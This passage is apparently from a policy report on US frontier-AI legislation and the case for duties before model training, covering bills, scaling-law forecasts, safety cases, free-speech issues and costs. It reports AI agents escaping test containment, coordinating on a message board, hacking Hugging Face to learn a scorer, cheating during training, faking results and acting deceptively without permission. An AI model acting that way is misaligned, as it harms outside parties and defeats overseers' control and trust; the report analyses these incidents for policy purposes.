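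Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to have more tools to make companies close gaps in their safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent (Fathom, 2026). This is a strong criticism, because if a verifier reported on day 60 that a developer could not reliably contain its test models, the Secretary might have clear evidence of bad practice but not of imminent mass harm. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, proposed new language on containment after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

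Another clause would make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A company could use the clause to challenge a repeat of the June suspension if the government gave that reason, but the clause would help less if officials said the aim was to keep technology from a foreign rival.

The bill would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers about risk disclosure, outside assessment or incident reporting. Its definition of outside assessment includes approval as a condition of training, so the bill would probably block a state from requiring training permits. A state might still be able to require a shutdown capability, which falls outside all three subjects.

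### Anthropic's draft: a judge decides first

Anthropic confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating its own bill. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend a model, but could not suspend one itself. The danger would have to be imminent and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The draft uses the same harm thresholds as the FRONTIER Act.

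Published accounts describe the government's power as covering a model's release or use. However, CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the draft bars any *other* agency from suspending development, deployment or internal use. This wording suggests that a judge could halt a training run at the Commerce Department's request, but the accounts leave this unclear.

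Involving a judge from the start would protect developers against suspensions made for political reasons or on weak evidence. Anthropic has particular reasons to want that protection, since AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* notes that the administration had banned the company from the Pentagon in February, months before the June suspension. But involving a judge would also slow officials down. If they learned on day 199 that a model could help people make a biological weapon, they would have one day to prepare a case before its release. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue an order that day and defend it later.

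Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent danger, as under the FRONTIER Act. They would register with the department, and developers could pay them as long as payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Anthropic's coverage test is broader in one way. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises the policy framework behind the draft, under which the rules apply to a company that trains very large models and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending condition would cover the well-funded start-up with no revenue that escapes most of the FRONTIER Act. Baker Botts also points out that no incident reported by the leading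 laboratories has caused $1 billion of damage or widespread deaths. The power could still be used, because the test concerns future harm, but a judge would have to rely heavily on forecasts. In early November, the law firm still described the bill as an early, private draft.

### The Senate draft and the AI Kill Switch Act

In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that a company could challenge a block in federal court. It is unclear whether a developer would have to wait for clearance, which would make the measure a gate, or could release a model unless the government objected. Klobuchar wanted developers to test their models with government experts, but the negotiators disagreed about who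 should run the tests.

The Senate draft might also affect training. It would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the Secretary of Commerce might be able to demand proof of reasonable steps. Since developers design a model before training it, the Secretary could demand that proof before training began, if the final wording allowed it.

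The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined other organisations in a letter urging the Senate to go further (ARI, 2026). They wanted the government to set binding standards and independent evaluators to examine models before deployment "both internally and externally". For the invented run, that would move the examination from day 200 to day 110. Gold (2026) had reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce the bill in mid-September, but no text appears to have followed.

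Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of AI systems after certain serious incidents. It would require companies to be able to shut down their systems, as SB 1047 would have done. But it covers only systems offered to others, and excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test of an unreleased model.

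The bill's revenue test would also exclude newly released models, because the operator must have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Officials might avoid this problem by treating a new model as part of an older product, such as an established chatbot.

### Where each measure stands

| Measure | Gate or stop power | Can it halt training? | Can it halt internal use? | Latest status |
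|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Neither | No | No | In force |
| S. 2938 | Gate, which opens when the developer cooperates | No, but officials can demand information | No | Referred to a Senate committee in 2025 |
| Export controls, as used in June 2026 | Stop power | Not reported | Not reported | Restrictions lifted on 30 June |
| FRONTIER Act | Stop power | Yes | Yes | In committee; its Democratic author is revising it |
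| Anthropic's draft | Stop power, through a judge | Probably | Probably | Private draft |
| Senate draft | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No published text |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Stop power | No, for an unreleased model | No, for an unreleased model | In a House committee |

S. 2938, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act will lapse in January 2027, like the other bills pending in Congress, unless Congress passes them first. Lieu wants his bill passed before then. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), so it has more support than most bills.

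Trahan may go ahead with a new version of the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte. Her outline of 19 November would override only weaker state laws, so California and New York could keep stricter rules. The revision would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The disclosure and audit duties would apply when one model helps to build the next inside a laboratory, so they could begin well before the new model's release.

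## The argument for duties before training, premise by premise

A legislator who wants a duty to apply by day 0 of the invented run, instead of at release on day 200, has to defend four claims:

1. An AI model can do serious harm before its release.
2. Somebody knows something useful about the model before training starts.
3. An authority can judge a training plan competently and lawfully.
4. The benefit exceeds the cost in delay, lost research and advantage to large companies.

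People often accept or reject these claims together, although a duty to notify depends on them much less than a permit does.

### Harm before release

The best evidence for the first claim is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company never meant to release was mainly responsible. OpenAI was training several such models by reinforcement learning in May and June, and it gave many of the training environments no internet access. But the agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks by themselves) could reach Artifactory, an internal store of software packages that could reach the internet. On 12 May an agent left a note there for other agents, and on 26 May an agent used it to send a request to the internet. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders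 who responded to an Artifactory outage in July did not know how significant it was.

OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory and resumed its tests on 8 July. One of them, ExploitGym, has 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. To find out what the models could do, the company ran the tests with weaker safeguards than it uses for customers. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, 54 days after an agent first reached the internet.

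METR did not examine the events during training, so OpenAI is the only source for them. According to The Decoder, METR has also documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Some of these are much milder than a break-in.

The Hugging Face incident killed nobody, and its known harm is far below the 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage that California uses to define catastrophic risk. It shows that an unreleased model can harm outsiders without anyone telling it to. The claim that such a model could cause a catastrophe is an inference from how capable the agents were and how long they went unnoticed.

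The timing also gives the argument only limited support. Reinforcement learning comes after pre-training, so on the invented calendar this kind of trouble would start after day 100. During pre-training, a model mostly learns to predict its training data and usually has no tools it could use to attack anyone, so a duty that applied between the two stages would have been early enough.

Theft is the main danger during those first 100 days. Weights are files, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's monitoring and train away its safeguards, whether or not the developer has released the model. A developer has to start securing its data centre before the weights are valuable, so the risk of theft supports a duty by day 0 better than the Hugging Face incident does.

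**Would containment rules be enough?** A critic could argue that the law should regulate test environments rather than training plans. OpenAI's findings partly support this. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails on its products would have detected the activity as unsafe, and a rule could have required those guardrails during tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the company failed to act on several earlier signs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a rule OpenAI has since set for itself, with a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

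But containment failed again in September, when another OpenAI agent got through a gap in the internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concedes that the company should not rely on isolation alone. The company also traced part of the problem to training. During one training run, attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding computer systems became more common, and the training then reinforced them. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considered the break-in a failure of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend) as much as of security.

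A containment rule that covers training also requires the developer to be ready to comply when training starts. The critic's objection therefore applies to a permit but not to a safety protocol, since a good protocol would consist largely of containment and monitoring.

### What a developer knows before training

Before training, a developer can tell an authority how much compute it will use, where the chips are, who can copy the weights and which services the model will have access to. It knows much less about what the model will be able to do.

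To forecast a model's abilities from planned compute, a developer first predicts the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. For N tokens,

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. *Perplexity* is e^L. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

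The developer trains a few small models and fits a curve such as

L = E + a × C^(−b)

where C is training compute, E is the lowest loss that any model could reach, and a and b come from the small runs. If b is 0.05, for example, ten times as much compute closes about 11% of the remaining gap to E. Such forecasts can be very accurate. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had predicted the model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

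Predicting abilities is harder. For the same report, OpenAI forecast GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems from runs with at most a thousandth of the compute. But it also described a reasoning task on which larger models had been doing worse, until GPT-4 reversed the trend. David Owen of Epoch AI measured forecasting errors in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024). When he extrapolated across a tenfold increase in compute, his forecasts were off by an average of 6 percentage points for the average score on a set of hard tasks, and 18 points for individual tasks.

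The models he studied are old, but the gap between the two figures matters for regulation because officials worry about particular abilities. If a developer forecasts that its model will correctly answer 40% of a set of questions on growing viruses, an error of 18 points could put the actual score at 22% or 58%. Nobody has established which of those scores would be dangerous.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published newer figures in November 2026. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the log-perplexity (the loss L) of successive models on OpenAI's internal code.

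| Log-perplexity | Model | Abilities that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | A recent model | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Not yet reached | Unknown |

If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the step from 0.91 to 0.76 lowers perplexity only from about 2.5 to 2.1. Pachocki writes that it was not clear in advance that these abilities would appear at these values. He expects further "transformative capabilities" in the next range, but doesn't know what they will be and suspects that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

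The metric also doesn't capture improvements made after pre-training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, though almost three years separate them. He attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 to post-training and reasoning, apart from one larger model. An official who forecast abilities from loss alone would have expected GPT-5.2 to be about as capable as GPT-4.

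According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, researchers at Google DeepMind objected that a low perplexity score does not prove accuracy, and Microsoft's AI chief said that scores from different laboratories are not directly comparable. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures, because the test data are private.

A model's behavior is even harder to foresee. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it was more deceptive than its predecessor and pushed ahead on tasks without asking permission. Researchers raised these concerns during internal testing, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that thezvi describes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. A forecast that assumed steady improvement in these respects would have been wrong about the direction of change.

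Information from before training can still be useful. An authority can learn that a run will be larger than any before it, and whether anyone has prepared for surprises. Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to cross certain limits until they can monitor their models better. Such a limit would only require predicting that something unfamiliar will probably appear, not which dangerous ability it will be. But this reasoning applies to every record-breaking run, including the harmless ones, so by itself it can't help an official decide which runs to refuse.

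### Can an authority judge a training plan?

Suppose OpenAI had needed a permit for its spring training runs. It could truthfully have stated in its application that it had not enabled internet access for many of the environments. A reviewer who accepted this would have approved the plan, but one who asked which services the agents could reach, and whether those services could reach the internet, would have found the gap.

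Few people outside the leading companies have the expertise to ask such questions. The three investigators who worked on METR's report spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They used about $400,000 in computing credits. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. A licensing office might have to review several such companies at once, with a deadline for each.

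*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that government can acquire the skill. Federal agencies would publish hazard levels for AI within six months, modelled on those for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories, and independent examiners would work inside the companies. The plan for examiners is more convincing than the plan for hazard levels. Nuclear regulators can require specific safeguards because engineers know how reactors fail, whereas Pachocki can't say what OpenAI's next models will do. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also wants outside evaluators to have employee-like access, and would have them assess training processes as well as finished models. Examiners with that access would give an authority better evidence whether or not developers needed a permit.

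Britain's AI Security Institute, which has spent three years testing frontier models, agrees in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge during development. But it is not seeking to mandate requirements and prefers to develop best practice with the industry. The institute is not a regulator, so this preference is weak evidence against requiring a permit, but it does show that accepting the first claim doesn't commit anyone to a permit requirement.

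A developer could make an official's job easier by arguing that its own plan is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already extended the idea to whether a system is safe enough to develop, which includes training it.

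OpenAI endorsed a version of this on 28 September 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company's guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese journalist 卜, describes the internal review. A colleague looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically.

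This is a notable change for a leading developer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Backs Federal AI Safety Framework As Capabilities Race Ahead* that earlier company frameworks had focused mainly on deploying finished models. But the statement does not support requiring a permit on day 0, because the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The hypothetical developer would owe its safety case around day 100, when it already had a base model. The people with a veto also work for the company, which loses money if the run stops.

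OpenAI also calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard. This difficulty matters to anyone who wants government licensing now, because without a rigorous standard an authority could approve every well-written document or refuse plans on instinct.

OpenAI has not settled what role it wants government to play. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published on 9 September, Lehane (2026) called on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety rules that depend on models' capabilities. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each successive capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that this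 proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

**Discretion.** A vague standard lets officials favour or punish particular companies. When the administration suspended Anthropic's models in June, outsiders could not rule out that it was favouring or punishing a company. A permit law could reduce this danger with written criteria, a deadline, reasons for refusal and an appeal. But the precise criteria would mostly concern the company rather than its future model, as in the Chinese Model Law.

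### The free-speech objection

In the United States, a developer could also argue that a training permit violates the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. No court appears to have decided whether training a model counts as speech.

The developer's best precedent would probably be *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, which involved a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption software. In 1999, a federal appeals panel ruled that his source code was speech and that the government's export licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, so it isn't binding. The developer could also cite a 1983 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink used by newspapers. The developer would argue that if the state can't single out the materials of speech for a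 tax, it can't require a licence for a language model.

The government would reply that a training run is conduct. Bernstein wrote his code to communicate ideas, but nobody writes a model's weights, and hardly anyone can read them. A compute threshold also applies regardless of the content of the model's output. Courts are more tolerant of a rule that restricts conduct for reasons unrelated to speech, even if it limits some speech as a side effect. The government seems to have the better argument about training, but its position would weaken if the permit depended on the views expressed in the model's output, as parts of China's test for chatbots do, or if it restricted the publication of weights or code.

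In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and allow prompt review by a judge. If a court treated training as speech, a training permit with no deadline would probably fail that test.

Requiring a developer to publish its safety protocol raises a different problem, because the Constitution also limits compelled speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled against a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. In December 2025 xAI brought a compelled-speech claim against a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. A developer could bring the same claim against a duty to publish its opinions about catastrophic risk. A duty to give confidential notice of a run's size and start date is much easier to defend, since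 governments routinely require companies to report plain facts about their business.

### Benefits and costs

At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, the hypothetical developer's 58,000 chips cost about $2.8 million a day. If they sat idle for the 55 days that the Chinese Model Law allows for a decision, the delay would cost about $153 million, more than half the price of the run. A developer that applied early or used the chips for other work would lose much less.

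To roughly break even at that price, a permit has to reduce the chance of a $1 billion disaster by about 15 percentage points for each run. For a $100 billion disaster, a reduction of 0.15 points is enough. People who expect AI to cause at most occasional hacking will therefore find a permit far too expensive, while people who fear mass deaths will find it cheap, and more detail about processing times won't settle their disagreement.

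Notification is much easier to justify. The Bureau of Industry and Security's estimate for its proposed rule works out to about 333 hours of work a year for each company, or about $67,000 at an assumed $200 an hour. The notices would be worth that cost if they let officials reduce the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by one in 15,000.

Companies have recently accepted delays of similar length without a law requiring permits. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and its new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the inference computation it monitors. According to InfoCom, Anthropic delayed the pre-training of new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any security incident. Six idle weeks would cost about $117 million for the hypothetical run.

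These pauses show that a leading company can survive a delay, though a delay it chooses itself is easier to survive. OpenAI complained on 30 November that its September pause had hurt it competitively, and that it had acted without knowing whether its rivals met comparable standards. A common rule would remove that disadvantage among the companies it covered but not against foreign competitors, which is why President Trump's description of AI as a race remains the most influential objection in Washington to a permit.

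A delay can also hold up safety research. When OpenAI tightened security on its research systems in August, a significant number of workloads stayed paused until engineers had moved them to secure environments. The company moved safety and alignment work first. A permit law would need a similar exception for such work, because researchers can't study how large models misbehave without training some.

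**The case against permits.** Industry groups and think tanks have mostly objected to the cost, as the California Chamber of Commerce did with SB 1047 and the Center for Data Innovation did with federal reporting. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that licensing model development would concentrate power in the few organisations allowed to do it. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a related argument that year in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, adding that training gets cheaper every year, so a licensing system would find it increasingly hard to keep capable models from those without a licence.

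The worry about concentration is a good objection to a badly designed permit. An established company has a compliance department and years of safety records, while a newcomer may have neither. A company that helps write the standard can also choose a measure that suits its own methods, and OpenAI has proposed limits based on a score for which it already has years of internal data. A permit that applies only to hundred-million-dollar training runs would not stop a start-up that can't afford one. The danger is greatest for well-funded newcomers, and later for everyone else if the threshold stays fixed while ordinary models grow past it.

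Another, less burdensome option is to punish developers afterwards. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. According to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*, the state alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing models without necessary safeguards, and cites the Hugging Face attack. The suit may make every developer more careful without delaying any training runs. It came four months after the attack, a delay that is tolerable when the victim has lost some data and can recover.

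### Which claims each duty needs

| Claim | Notification | Safety protocol | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm can occur before release | Helpful: it gives officials a reason to want early warning | Essential | Essential |
| Somebody knows something useful before training | Only the size and date of the run | Only the developer's own precautions | Enough to tell an acceptable run from an unacceptable one |
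| An authority can judge the plan | Hardly: officials must understand a report and keep it secret | Little at the start, more if the law sets a standard that officials enforce | Essential, within a deadline |
| The benefit exceeds the cost | Easy to meet | Depends on how demanding the protocol is | Hard to meet unless the possible harm is very large |

The evidence on forecasting weakens the case for approval the most. If nobody can predict a model's abilities from the training plan, an authority can't use those abilities to tell dangerous runs from safe ones, and has to judge the developer's precautions instead. A legislature might still want to require a permit so that an authority can check those precautions, but it would have to explain why inspecting them during training would be worse. Its best answer is that an inspector who finds poor security on day 30 of training may be too late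 to prevent a theft.

A safety protocol can still be useful when a developer can't predict what its model will be able to do. A developer in that position has more reason to decide in advance how often to test the model, who must hear about a warning and what would make the company stop. OpenAI's internal team saw disallowed internet access in late May. A protocol that required the team to tell the people in charge of security, and required those people to pause the runs, might have prevented the break-in six weeks later, even if no official had read it beforehand.

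Most objections to licensing do not apply to notification. A person can believe that officials would judge training plans poorly, that a permit would violate the First Amendment and that delay would let China take the lead, and still want the government to know that a very large training run starts next month. Opposing notification requires a separate argument, for instance that hackers would steal the reports or that a register of training runs would later lead to permits. Better security can reduce the first risk. The second is a political prediction that may be right, but the American federal reporting scheme was revoked without leading to a licence requirement.

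Notice also achieves less than its supporters sometimes suggest. If OpenAI had reported its spring training runs under the rule the Commerce Department proposed in 2024, officials would have known about the runs and could have asked how the company isolated its agents. But the answer would have reassured them unless they had thought to ask about Artifactory.
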